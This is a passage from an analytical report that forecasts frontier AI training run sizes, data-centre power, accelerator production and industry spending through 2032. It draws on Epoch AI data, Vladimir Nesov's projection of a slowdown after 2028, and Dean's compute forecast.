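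Power is growing more slowly than that. The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would rise from 1.2 GW to about 4.3 GW by the spring of 2028. But the largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would have only 2.3 GW by then. Epoch AI counts only sites where construction has begun, and companies can build a working data centre on empty land in under two years, so work on larger sites for 2029 and 2030 may not have started. Still, 16 million H100-equivalents at Hyperion's projected efficiency would draw 6.3 GW of IT power, so a 2030 run on this scale probably needs either much more efficient chips or several sites.

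The 2024 study's forecast of about 30 GW for all US AI data centres in 2030 now looks too low. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, most of them in the US, already have 20.4 GW including cooling, and Epoch AI and EPRI consider more than 50 GW in the US plausible by 2030. If one company could still use 26% of that for a single training run, the run would have 13 GW instead of 8 GW.

The chip forecast has held up well. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. If the installed total keeps growing 2.3× a year, as *AI in 2030* expects, it will reach about 570 million at the end of 2029, and 26% of that is nearly 150 million, compared with the 2024 study's median of 100 million.

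Training runs are also about as large as the study's trend projected. Growth of 4× a year from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 gives 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026, close to the central guess of 10²⁷ for Astra. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by September 2030 would take growth of about 3.8× a year from Astra's estimated size.

### From 2030 to 2032

The 2024 study stops at 2030. Two more years of growth at 4× a year would multiply its result by 16, to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is a reasonable middle case for 2032, well below the 4 × 10³¹ FLOP reached by extending the 5× trend from Grok 4 to mid-2032. But it is an extrapolation, and several of the study's limits are close to it.

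A training run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP needs about 160 million H100-equivalents in 8-bit, assuming 40% utilisation over nine months, the longest run the study allows. These would need around 40 GW if efficiency follows the study's trend, or about 30 GW including cooling if it starts at Hyperion's projected level and improves 1.28× a year. Both figures are well above the total power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database today. The top of the study's range for power spread across several sites, 45 GW, would just cover the higher figure, but that was an upper bound for 2030 and assumed that almost everything went right.

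The other limits are looser. A run of this size would need about 3.2 quadrillion tokens under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which is six times the indexed web but inside the study's range. It is at the low end of the study's range for the delay limit, so engineers might need faster links or larger batches. The installed base of chips could easily supply 160 million H100-equivalents if it kept growing 2.3× a year. I therefore think 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP is possible in 2032 but near the upper end of what the grid can support, and I expect a developer that attempts it to train across many sites.

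### Feasible and paid for

Epoch AI estimated what developers could do, and said that whether they would do it depended on their willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. It argued that they might, because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace much of their labour would justify trillions in investment.

An appendix illustrates this with a model in which a household chooses how much consumption to give up so that full automation arrives in 20 years instead of 30. The household gives up 26% of its consumption each year, or about $4.7 trillion for the US. However, the model assumes that consumption becomes infinite once automation arrives, which makes almost any sacrifice worthwhile. It also measures what faster automation is worth to society as a whole, whereas a company can spend only what it earns or what investors will lend it, and would keep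 only part of the gains.

The 2030 run might be cheaper than Epoch AI suggested. Epoch's inputs give 16 million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each, or $480 billion, and an eightfold gain in price-performance by 2030 would reduce that to about $60 billion. If a Blackwell chip costs $40,000 in late 2025 and price-performance grows 40% a year, the chips for a six-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030 would cost about $47 billion at 8-bit precision and $94 billion at 16-bit. Pilz and colleagues' estimate of $200 billion is higher mainly because their trends imply that price-performance grows only about 1.3× a year, and because they start from Colossus, which has H100-generation hardware at $35,000 per chip.

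Companies are already spending sums of that order on single sites. Epoch AI projects that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 will have cost $58 billion by early 2027 and the first phase of Meta's Hyperion $62 billion, including buildings. The whole site for the 2030 run would cost its developer perhaps $85 billion to $170 billion, up to about three times as much as either. Raising the money is getting harder, though. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, and Meta has financed part of Hyperion with a $27 billion off-balance-sheet deal.

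A 2032 run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP over nine months would require a much larger investment. If price-performance improves 40% a year for seven years, the chips would cost about $240 billion for 8-bit training or $480 billion for 16-bit, and the complete sites would cost $430 billion to $860 billion. The $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for Stargate is within that range, but they are spreading it over many sites, which will also have to serve ChatGPT.

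## The projection that growth slows after 2028

A 2032 run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP would require a developer to keep multiplying its hardware budget until it reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that budgets would stop multiplying around 2028. Run size would then grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, so the largest run of 2032 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

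### How the projection works

The argument starts from three clusters, each large enough to train the biggest models of its year. The third is the site in Abilene, Texas, that the data-centre company Crusoe is building for OpenAI. The cost figures mostly cover racks and networking, and the speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Year | Chips | Speed (FLOP/s) | Hardware cost | Run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
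| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10¹⁸ | | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 (projected) | | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

The speed of the largest training systems grew about 3.55× a year from 2022 to 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, spending grew about 2.35× a year and price-performance about 1.4×, so higher spending accounted for roughly 70% of the growth in those two years on a logarithmic scale. If spending kept growing 2.35× a year, the hardware would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called borderline plausible. By 2030 it would cost $770 billion, which Nesov thought probably couldn't happen unless AI became much more capable first.

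If the budget stays at $140 billion after 2028, only price-performance is left, at 1.4× a year. Four years of that multiply the 2028 run by 1.4⁴, or 3.8:

5 × 10²⁸ × 3.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Epoch AI judged a run of this size feasible in 2030, two years earlier than Nesov projects. On Nesov's path, compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but another 2,000-fold increase at 1.4× a year would take 22 years.

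The cost relation gives a similar budget. If, as assumed earlier, a Blackwell costs $40,000 and price-performance grows 40% a year, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2032 would need about $98 billion of chips, or about $134 billion including racks and networking. These figures are for 16-bit training at 40% utilisation over 3.5 months, the run length Nesov assumes.

Even on a fixed budget, the size of a run depends on its length and numerical precision. Nesov expects runs to lengthen once clusters grow more slowly and training methods settle. At 8.6 months, Epoch AI's estimate of the best length, the same cluster would reach 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and training in 8-bit would at least double that. A developer that never spent more than $140 billion on a cluster could therefore train a model with about 10³⁰ FLOP in 2032.

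The projection applies if AI does not become a transformative commercial success before about 2029. Based on today's technology giants, Nesov estimates that a company with a product mildly useful to everyone earns on the order of $100 billion a year. That revenue could support a $200 billion project every two years, with $140 billion for computing hardware and $60 billion for buildings, power and cooling. If AI instead did a large part of the world's paid work, the market would be tens of trillions of dollars and budgets could keep growing.

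Nesov doubted that more compute would bring that success, both because reinforcement learning had shown little sign in early 2025 of helping far beyond mathematics and coding, and because there was a shortage of text. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. They need less compute than older designs for the same quality, but Nesov estimates that they need up to 240 training tokens for each parameter in use, compared with 20 under the Chinchilla rule. At that ratio, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as the indexed web contains.

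### What Nesov has revised

The 2026 cluster turned out almost exactly as projected. Epoch AI counts 1.02 million H100-equivalents at Abilene, or about 10²¹ FLOP/s in 16-bit precision. The training run was smaller than projected because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about a quarter of that many chips. If Astra took 10²⁷ FLOP, training compute would have to grow 7× a year to reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028.

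Nesov's later notes, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, project slower growth that lasts longer. They put the largest models of 2026 at about 10²⁷ FLOP, trained on 300 MW of chips, and those of 2031 at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, trained on 10 GW. That is 2.9× a year for five years, compared with the original 3.55×, and the notes now refer to a "2032+ compute slowdown". If compute then grew by 1.4× to 2.9× in the next year, the 2032 run would use between 3 × 10²⁹ and 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

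The new figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for 2031 is in 8-bit operations, while the figure derived from the 2025 post is in 16-bit operations. Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Nesov calculates that a gigawatt of Rubin racks supplies about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 8-bit. Ten gigawatts at 40% utilisation for three months would perform 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 8-bit, close to the 2031 figure, but only about 4 × 10²⁸ in 16-bit.

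Nesov thinks a leading developer could have about 40 GW by the end of 2030, including the 10 GW for training. OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 2 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and about 10 GW a year later. Nesov reads data from the research firm SemiAnalysis as showing that the whole industry adds about 45 GW each year from 2027 to 2030. To grow from 10 GW to 40 GW, one developer would need about 22% of the capacity added from 2028 to 2030, up from about 16% in 2027.

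That estimate already assumes a great deal of financing. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion, according to *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), so 45 GW costs more than $2 trillion a year.

Nesov has also become less doubtful about what training can achieve. GPT-6 Astra seemed to Nesov close to being able to learn any engineering-type skill, which Nesov had previously expected only from the models of 2027. That somewhat raises the chance of the commercial success that would postpone the slowdown.

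### Whether the money is running out

Large technology companies pay for most AI chips, and in 2026 their spending on buildings and equipment began to exceed the cash their operations generated. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to early 2026, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year while their operating cash flow grew 23%. As those growth rates implied, spending caught up with cash flow in the third quarter. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports $556.9 billion of capital spending in the first nine months of 2026, against $542.9 billion of operating cash flow. A year earlier, the five companies had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

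The five companies have already made most of the easy savings. Their share buybacks fell 83% to $13.6 billion, and Alphabet and Meta bought back nothing. Including dividends, the five paid shareholders $50.6 billion in nine months, so ending every payout would free only about $67 billion a year.

The rest has to come from lenders and investors. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter, and Alphabet raised $29 billion of debt and $12.4 billion from selling shares. Meta plans to raise $97.5 billion from a share sale, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026).

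Investors disliked the results. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its report, their largest one-day drop ever, and the Nasdaq 100 was down more than 5.8% for October as the month ended. Phillips (2026) noted in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta's shares fell even though its earnings looked strong at first glance. S&P Global Ratings expects free operating cash flow at six large companies, including SpaceX, to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). A developer would have to pay for Nesov's $140 billion system during those years.

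So far the pressure has changed how companies fund their spending more than how much they spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from the $640 billion or more they planned in January. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Yicai reports that the industry expects spending of $1.3 trillion in 2027. Cloud revenue is growing by 39% a year at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google.

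These budgets make $140 billion look much less extreme than it did in 2025. In a reply under the original post, Nesov assumed the largest cloud companies could afford about $80 billion a year. Amazon alone now plans to spend $220 billion in 2026. SpaceX aims to add 6 to 8 GW in 2027, and possibly more than 10. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that this would cost $300–500 billion, although SpaceX is much less profitable than the big cloud companies. Most of this money buys computing for many customers, but a company with such a budget could build a $140 billion training system by concentrating its spending.

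Developers without Amazon's cash can borrow against contracts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how Anthropic pays for its TPUs and the data centres that house them. Institutional investors lend the money up front against Anthropic's long-term payments, and Google and Broadcom, which profit from the chips, take on part of the risk. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

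The conclusion seems right for the next year or two. Beyond that, the arrangement depends on suppliers who are themselves short of cash. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter, partly because it was building up stocks of TPUs to sell and partly because of a $5.2 billion European Union fine. If lenders began to doubt Google's willingness to back these contracts, Anthropic would lose its cheapest source of money.

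### The revenue a training system needs

Lenders and shareholders can carry a developer for a few years, but customers have to pay for the system in the end. For a $140 billion system, the annual cost follows from a few assumptions:

- The site needs another $60 billion for buildings, power and cooling and draws 5 GW, as Nesov assumes.
- The computing hardware lasts five years and the rest lasts 12, close to the lifetimes that Nesov uses.
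- Investors require a 10% annual return.
- Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Level payments over those lifetimes come to $37 billion a year for the hardware and $9 billion for the rest. Electricity adds $3.5 billion, for a total of about $49 billion before staff and maintenance. If each gigawatt costs $50 billion instead of $40 billion, the total is $61 billion. Nesov's rule of thumb of $12 billion per gigawatt-year gives $60 billion.

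No developer can spend all its revenue on its training system, because it must also serve customers and pay staff. Anthropic spent at least 36% of its revenue on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The table therefore shows how much revenue a developer would need if it spent half or a quarter of that revenue on the system. The $500 billion system has the same proportions as the smaller one and draws about 18 GW.

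| Hardware cost | Hardware pays for itself in | Annual cost | Revenue needed, at half | Revenue needed, at a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140 billion | 5 years | $49 billion | $98 billion | $197 billion |
| $140 billion | 2 years | $93 billion | $186 billion | $372 billion |
| $500 billion | 5 years | $176 billion | $350 billion | $700 billion |
| $500 billion | 2 years | $332 billion | $660 billion | $1.3 trillion |

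The two-year rows assume the chips lose most of their value once the next generation arrives. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, since older chips can still serve customers and H100 rental prices rose during 2026. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* includes a similar estimate by Nesov of at least $50 billion a year for training on 5 GW and about $100 billion for all of the developer's compute.

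Anthropic's revenue was over $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of over $46 billion (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*). To support the $140 billion system over five years, that revenue would have to grow by 46% to 107% a year until mid-2028. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Their growth could slow drastically and still be enough to support the system. The system's annual cost would be about 40% of the $121 billion that OpenAI projects for compute in 2028.

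To pay for the $500 billion system in mid-2030, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 66% to 98% a year for four years, reaching $350 billion to $700 billion. That is roughly two to four times the $184 billion or so a year that Amazon's cloud business, the largest in the world, now takes in. An AI developer could reach that size by 2030, but only if AI brings in far more than the $100 billion a year that Nesov took as a guide.

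The calculation supports Nesov's mechanism but suggests that growth may slow later than 2028. Current revenue trends could support at least one budget increase beyond $140 billion. The old trend implies a $770 billion system in 2030, which would require one developer to bring in $540 billion to $1.1 trillion a year, and it is much harder to see where that revenue would come from.

### Why the slowdown would be gradual

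Holding the budget flat after 2028 is the extreme case, because it implies that AI revenue stops growing then too. If developers keep spending the same share of their revenue, the budget grows as fast as revenue, and run size grows at that rate multiplied by 1.4. The table starts from $140 billion and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and assumes the system costs half of revenue over its five-year life.

| Budget growth after 2028 | Growth of run size | Hardware cost in 2032 | Revenue needed | Run in 2032 (FLOP) |
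|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4× | $140 billion | $98 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 10% a year | 1.5× | $205 billion | $144 billion | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| 25% a year | 1.75× | $340 billion | $240 billion | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| 50% a year | 2.1× | $710 billion | $500 billion | 10³⁰ |
| 100% a year | 2.8× | $2.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion | 3 × 10³⁰ |

In the discussion under the 2025 post, Nesov and a commenter settled on the 10% row as a long-run average. The last row reaches 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, the same size that continued growth of 4× a year would give, and the racks and networking would cost $2.2 trillion. That is much higher than the earlier estimate of $240–480 billion for the chips, because the table assumes 16-bit training and 3.5-month runs. A developer could reach the same size for much less with longer runs and 8-bit arithmetic.

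Developers can also grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Most AI compute still goes to other companies and other uses, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown partly by buying more of it. Once they hold a large share, their growth will depend on total chip production.

Longer construction times stretch the slowdown over more years. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, but very large data centres usually take one to three years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between the investment and the finished cluster. This would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. Investors who wait to see what one system earns before paying for the next would add to the delay.

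A company can also postpone a cluster cheaply until quite late. Computing hardware is about 70% of the capital cost, and Nesov notes that a developer doesn't need to buy it until the last year before the site opens. An empty site costs perhaps $2 billion per gigawatt-year, compared with $10–15 billion for a working one. A developer with disappointing revenue can therefore delay its chip orders by a year and buy the next generation instead.

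That flexibility could also make a downturn sharp, since many developers might delay their orders at once. Nesov expects budgets to fall in the early 2030s and then grow faster from a lower base, rather than rise smoothly by 10% a year. The precedent is the dot-com boom, when the largest telecoms projects around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and companies such as Global Crossing went bankrupt soon afterwards. If a crash like that came in 2030 or 2031, the largest run of 2032 could be smaller than 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

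## From the largest run to total spending on accelerators

The largest training run uses only a small share of the accelerators bought worldwide. The $3.1 billion of H100s in the Grok 4 example equal about 1.6% of the $196 billion spent on AI chips in 2025. To get from the cost of a run to total GPU demand, a forecaster also has to estimate this share for 2032.

### What the rest of the chips do

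Developers do a lot of computing before and after the run that produces a finished model. They test ideas in smaller runs, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Once a model is ready, they need chips for inference, which means running it for users.

The best-documented example is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference and about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D). The R&D figure includes $2 billion for research compute, which is partly a guess. The reported figure was $1 billion, but the accounts spread the cost over "multiple years", and Epoch AI doubled it by assuming two years.

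Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final run for each model that OpenAI released or announced around that year. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. All the final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of spending on R&D compute.

Denain and Wu made the same estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They converted the FLOP counts of the companies' models into dollars, using assumed utilisation and rental prices. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

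All three shares of spending are below 30%, but only OpenAI was among the leading developers. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

GPT-4.5 took about 8% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending for the year, but chip demand depends on the share of the company's chips that the run occupied. At the middle of Epoch AI's range, it used 63,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 at the end of 2024, and fewer in the summer, when the run was probably under way. The run therefore occupied at least a sixth of OpenAI's chips, though only for about four months.

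A larger research budget doesn't always mean a larger final run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Inference was growing even faster. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used nearly three times as much compute for R&D as for inference in 2024, but roughly equal amounts in 2025.

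### Who uses the chips

Companies other than the leading developers use most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The clearest evidence is OpenAI's disclosure that its data-centre power rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this power into a number of chips using the specifications of Nvidia's servers. OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16 billion for 2025 gives a similar estimate.

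Epoch AI's later estimates for the five leading developers at the end of 2025 are:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

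The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it took two quarters, 12 million were running and the developers used about half.

The estimates for Google and Meta are the least certain because both companies also use their chips for other things. Meta runs its advertising and content recommendations on large AI models, and Google rents out about half of its AI computing or sells services on it. Much of the rest goes to smaller model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and work on images, biology and robotics.

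Nvidia's customer mix looks similar. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, expects AI labs to make up about a quarter of the company's business next year (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*).

### The largest run as a share of spending

Total spending follows from the cluster cost in one step:

total yearly spending on accelerators = cluster cost of the largest run ÷ its share of that spending

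Epoch AI estimates that chip spending in the four quarters of 2025, in constant dollars, was $42 billion, $43 billion, $51 billion and $60 billion, or $196 billion in total. The $3.1 billion in the Grok 4 example is 1.6% of that total. With the other run lengths in the example, the share ranges from 1.0% for 200 days to 3.2% for 60 days.

The total covers only chips, not servers, networks or buildings, and omits a few in-house designs such as Microsoft's Maia. It also counts chips when they are sold, and xAI probably bought many of its H100s in 2024. The 1.6% is therefore a ratio for scaling up from the largest run to total spending, not the exact share that buyers in any year spent on one run.

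The same calculation for other runs gives about 1% to 3%. The low estimate of the 2026 total is $196 billion × 1.7, based on the growth trend explained below. The high estimate is $196 billion × 1.97, based on the growth Nvidia expects in its revenue this fiscal year. For 2027, the low estimate grows by 1.7× again and the high estimate grows by 75%, based on Nvidia's guidance.

| Run | Cost of its chips | World chip spending | Share |
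|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, against 2024 | $3.1 billion | $120 billion | 2.6% |
| Grok 4, against 2025 | $3.1 billion | $196 billion | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, against 2026 | $4 billion | $330–390 billion | 1.0–1.2% |
| OpenAI's 400,000-GPU run, if in 2027 | $16 billion | $570–680 billion | 2.4–2.8% |

The share fell for two years because the largest known runs hardly grew while total spending roughly tripled. An undisclosed larger run would raise any of these figures.

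The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI. If the largest run resumed growing 5× a year and its length stayed the same, its share would double every year, from 1.6% in 2025 to 51% in 2030 and more than 100% in 2031. Run growth must therefore slow to the growth rate of chip production before then, whatever chips cost.

The share of the world's chips that one training run can use depends on how many of them a single developer controls and how many of those it puts into the run. Both could rise. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after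 five.

Demand for inference, by contrast, gives a developer with paying customers waiting a strong reason to keep its chips away from a very large run. Epoch AI reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens is growing about 10× a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3–4×.

A forecast of total chip spending depends heavily on the share assumed for the largest run. A $100 billion cluster in 2032 would imply about $6 trillion of chip spending at a 1.6% share, $2 trillion at 5% and $400 billion at 25%. The 25% figure is about the share of the world's chips that Epoch AI allowed for a single run in its 2024 scaling study. It is safer to forecast total production separately, then check whether the share a run would need is believable.

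### A forecast built from chip production

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) starts from the parts that chips need and works up to one company's computing power. Dean wrote it for AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research by 2027.

The first part is the silicon wafers that manufacturers cut into processors. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. Even if AI chip output doubled every year, it would use no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027, so wafers would not limit production.

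Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were much tighter constraints. TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6× a year, and SK Hynix, the largest memory supplier, expected demand to grow at the same rate. Dean thought output of both would grow faster than that, doubling each year. But newer chips are harder to package and need taller stacks of memory, so Dean divided 2 by 1.2 and estimated that chip production would grow about 1.65× a year.

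Better chips also increase performance per square millimetre of silicon 1.35× a year. Together, the two factors make the world's computing power grow about 2.25× a year.

The forecast also has the leading company's share of the world's AI compute growing 1.5× a year, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. Because the world total is growing too, the company's own compute grows 3.4× a year. Dean expected it to use only about 20% of this compute for training runs in 2027, with 35% going to experiments and 20% to generating data. All its training runs together would take 3–4% of the world's AI compute, or 5–7% of the chips produced that year.

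Actual production has been higher than Dean expected:

| | Dean's forecast | Outcome or current trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced in 2025 | 11 million H100-equivalents | about 13.5 million |
| Total stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold |
| Largest developer, end of 2025 | about 1.6 million | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Chips produced in 2026 | 25 million | about 34 million |
| Total stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 54 million |

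The outcomes are based on 8-bit speed. Dean's measure also includes the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's GB300, and on that basis 2025 production was nearly 16 million, over 40% above the forecast. The 2026 figures are based on the assumption that sales grow 2.5× over the year. At that pace, the stock would reach Dean's end-of-2027 figure of 100 million around the third quarter of 2027.

Sales in 2026 seem to be keeping up. Epoch AI found that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Those chips amount to 2 million H100-equivalents, as many as Dean estimates the world produced in 2023.

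Dean's forecast of $600 billion in AI data-centre spending in 2026 was also too low. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies alone were expected to spend nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI expects the total for all companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year.

The forecast was right about which parts would be scarce. In March 2026, Somala found in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that packaging and high-bandwidth memory had limited production in 2025, while the supply of the processors themselves had not. Memory has since become even scarcer.

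Dean expected wafers to limit chip production after 2027, slowing its growth from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year. That looks early given Dean's own numbers. Dean forecast 25 million H100-sized chips in 2027, up from 3 million in 2023, which would need about a quarter of 2023 wafer capacity. TSMC was expanding that capacity by roughly 15% a year, so the chips would need only about 14% of capacity in 2027.

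But Nvidia's Rubin chips are made only on the newer of the two lines, which phone and computer makers need too. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang expects Nvidia to sell $1 trillion of AI hardware* (2026) describes TSMC's expansion as rather conservative. Wafer supply could still be the limit around 2030, after memory makers catch up.

### Checking the growth of spending

If the computing power sold grows 2.5× a year and the amount each dollar buys grows 1.49× a year, spending grows by 2.5 ÷ 1.49, or about 1.7× a year. If price-performance grew 40% a year instead, spending would grow about 1.8× a year.

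The 2.5× rate has held only since 2024. Growth was about 6× in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Its data did not include Rubin sales.

The division is also a weaker check than it looks, because both rates come from the same database. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the number of Nvidia chips by dividing Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices. If an estimated price is too high, the estimates of computing power and price-performance are both too low, and the errors cancel in the division.

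Epoch AI's chip counts are fairly close to what Nvidia has disclosed. Huang said the company had sold 4 million GPUs of the H100 generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

Company accounts are more direct evidence of spending. Epoch AI's total for 2025 is 1.6 times its total for 2024. Nvidia's revenue rose by about the same factor, from $130.5 billion to $215 billion, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. According to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Could Generate $741 Billion in Revenue Next Year* (2026), it should reach $423.7 billion in the current fiscal year, 1.97 times the previous year's revenue. The 1.7× trend is therefore slightly low for 2026.

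### Nvidia's guidance

In August 2026, Nvidia forecast its revenue a full year ahead for the first time. It expected growth of 70% in the fiscal year from February 2027 to January 2028, while analysts had expected 44%. Huang said demand was growing faster, but 70% was what Nvidia's suppliers could support. In November, after Huang had left, Nvidia raised the forecast to 75%, which implies revenue of $741 billion.

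Nvidia gains from optimistic forecasts, since they support its share price and encourage customers to order early. It also helps finance some of the demand for its chips. Gerut reports that Nvidia has announced investments of nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. According to Tom's Hardware, its guarantees for other companies' obligations could cost it up to $118 billion, of which $105 billion is for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Critics call this circular financing. Kress disputes this and says outside investors judge every deal on its merits.

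However, Nvidia is already ordering parts for the sales in its one-year forecast. It expects a gross margin of 72–73% next year, so producing $741 billion of sales would cost it roughly $200–207 billion. It has already committed $203 billion to suppliers for that year, though this doesn't guarantee that customers will pay.

Nvidia's previous long-range forecast was too low. In March 2026, Huang expected $1 trillion of AI hardware sales from 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's total revenue for the three matching fiscal years is now on course for about $1.4 trillion, roughly 90% of it from data-centre products.

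Part of the 75% growth will come from higher prices. Nvidia has been raising prices by about 15% to cover the cost of memory, according to an investor whom Gerut quotes, and plans further changes next year. If all prices rose 15%, the volume of hardware would grow only about 52%.

Nvidia's forecast for 2030 has much less support. On a call in May 2026, Kress said that spending on AI infrastructure could reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year by the end of the decade, according to 許 in *兩年突破1兆美元？*. Huang gave the same range on that call, but for the largest cloud companies alone, and put their current spending at about $1 trillion. At the time, analysts expected those companies to spend only $1.03 trillion in 2028. Huang repeated the forecast in the autumn, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Just Reaffirmed His Jaw-Dropping Projection for 2030* (2026).

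Nvidia has committed only $92 billion for the fiscal year after next and $26 billion for all later years. Suppliers rarely take orders that far ahead, so the low figures are weak evidence about demand, but with so little committed, the 2030 forecast rests on Nvidia's judgement alone. Investors have become less confident, and Hindustan Times' *'We've got this'* attributes the fall in Nvidia's shares before the November results partly to fears that AI spending will slow.

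Even so, growing from $1 trillion in 2026 to $3–4 trillion in 2030 would require an increase of only 32–41% a year, about half the present rate.

### Carrying the trend to 2030 and 2032

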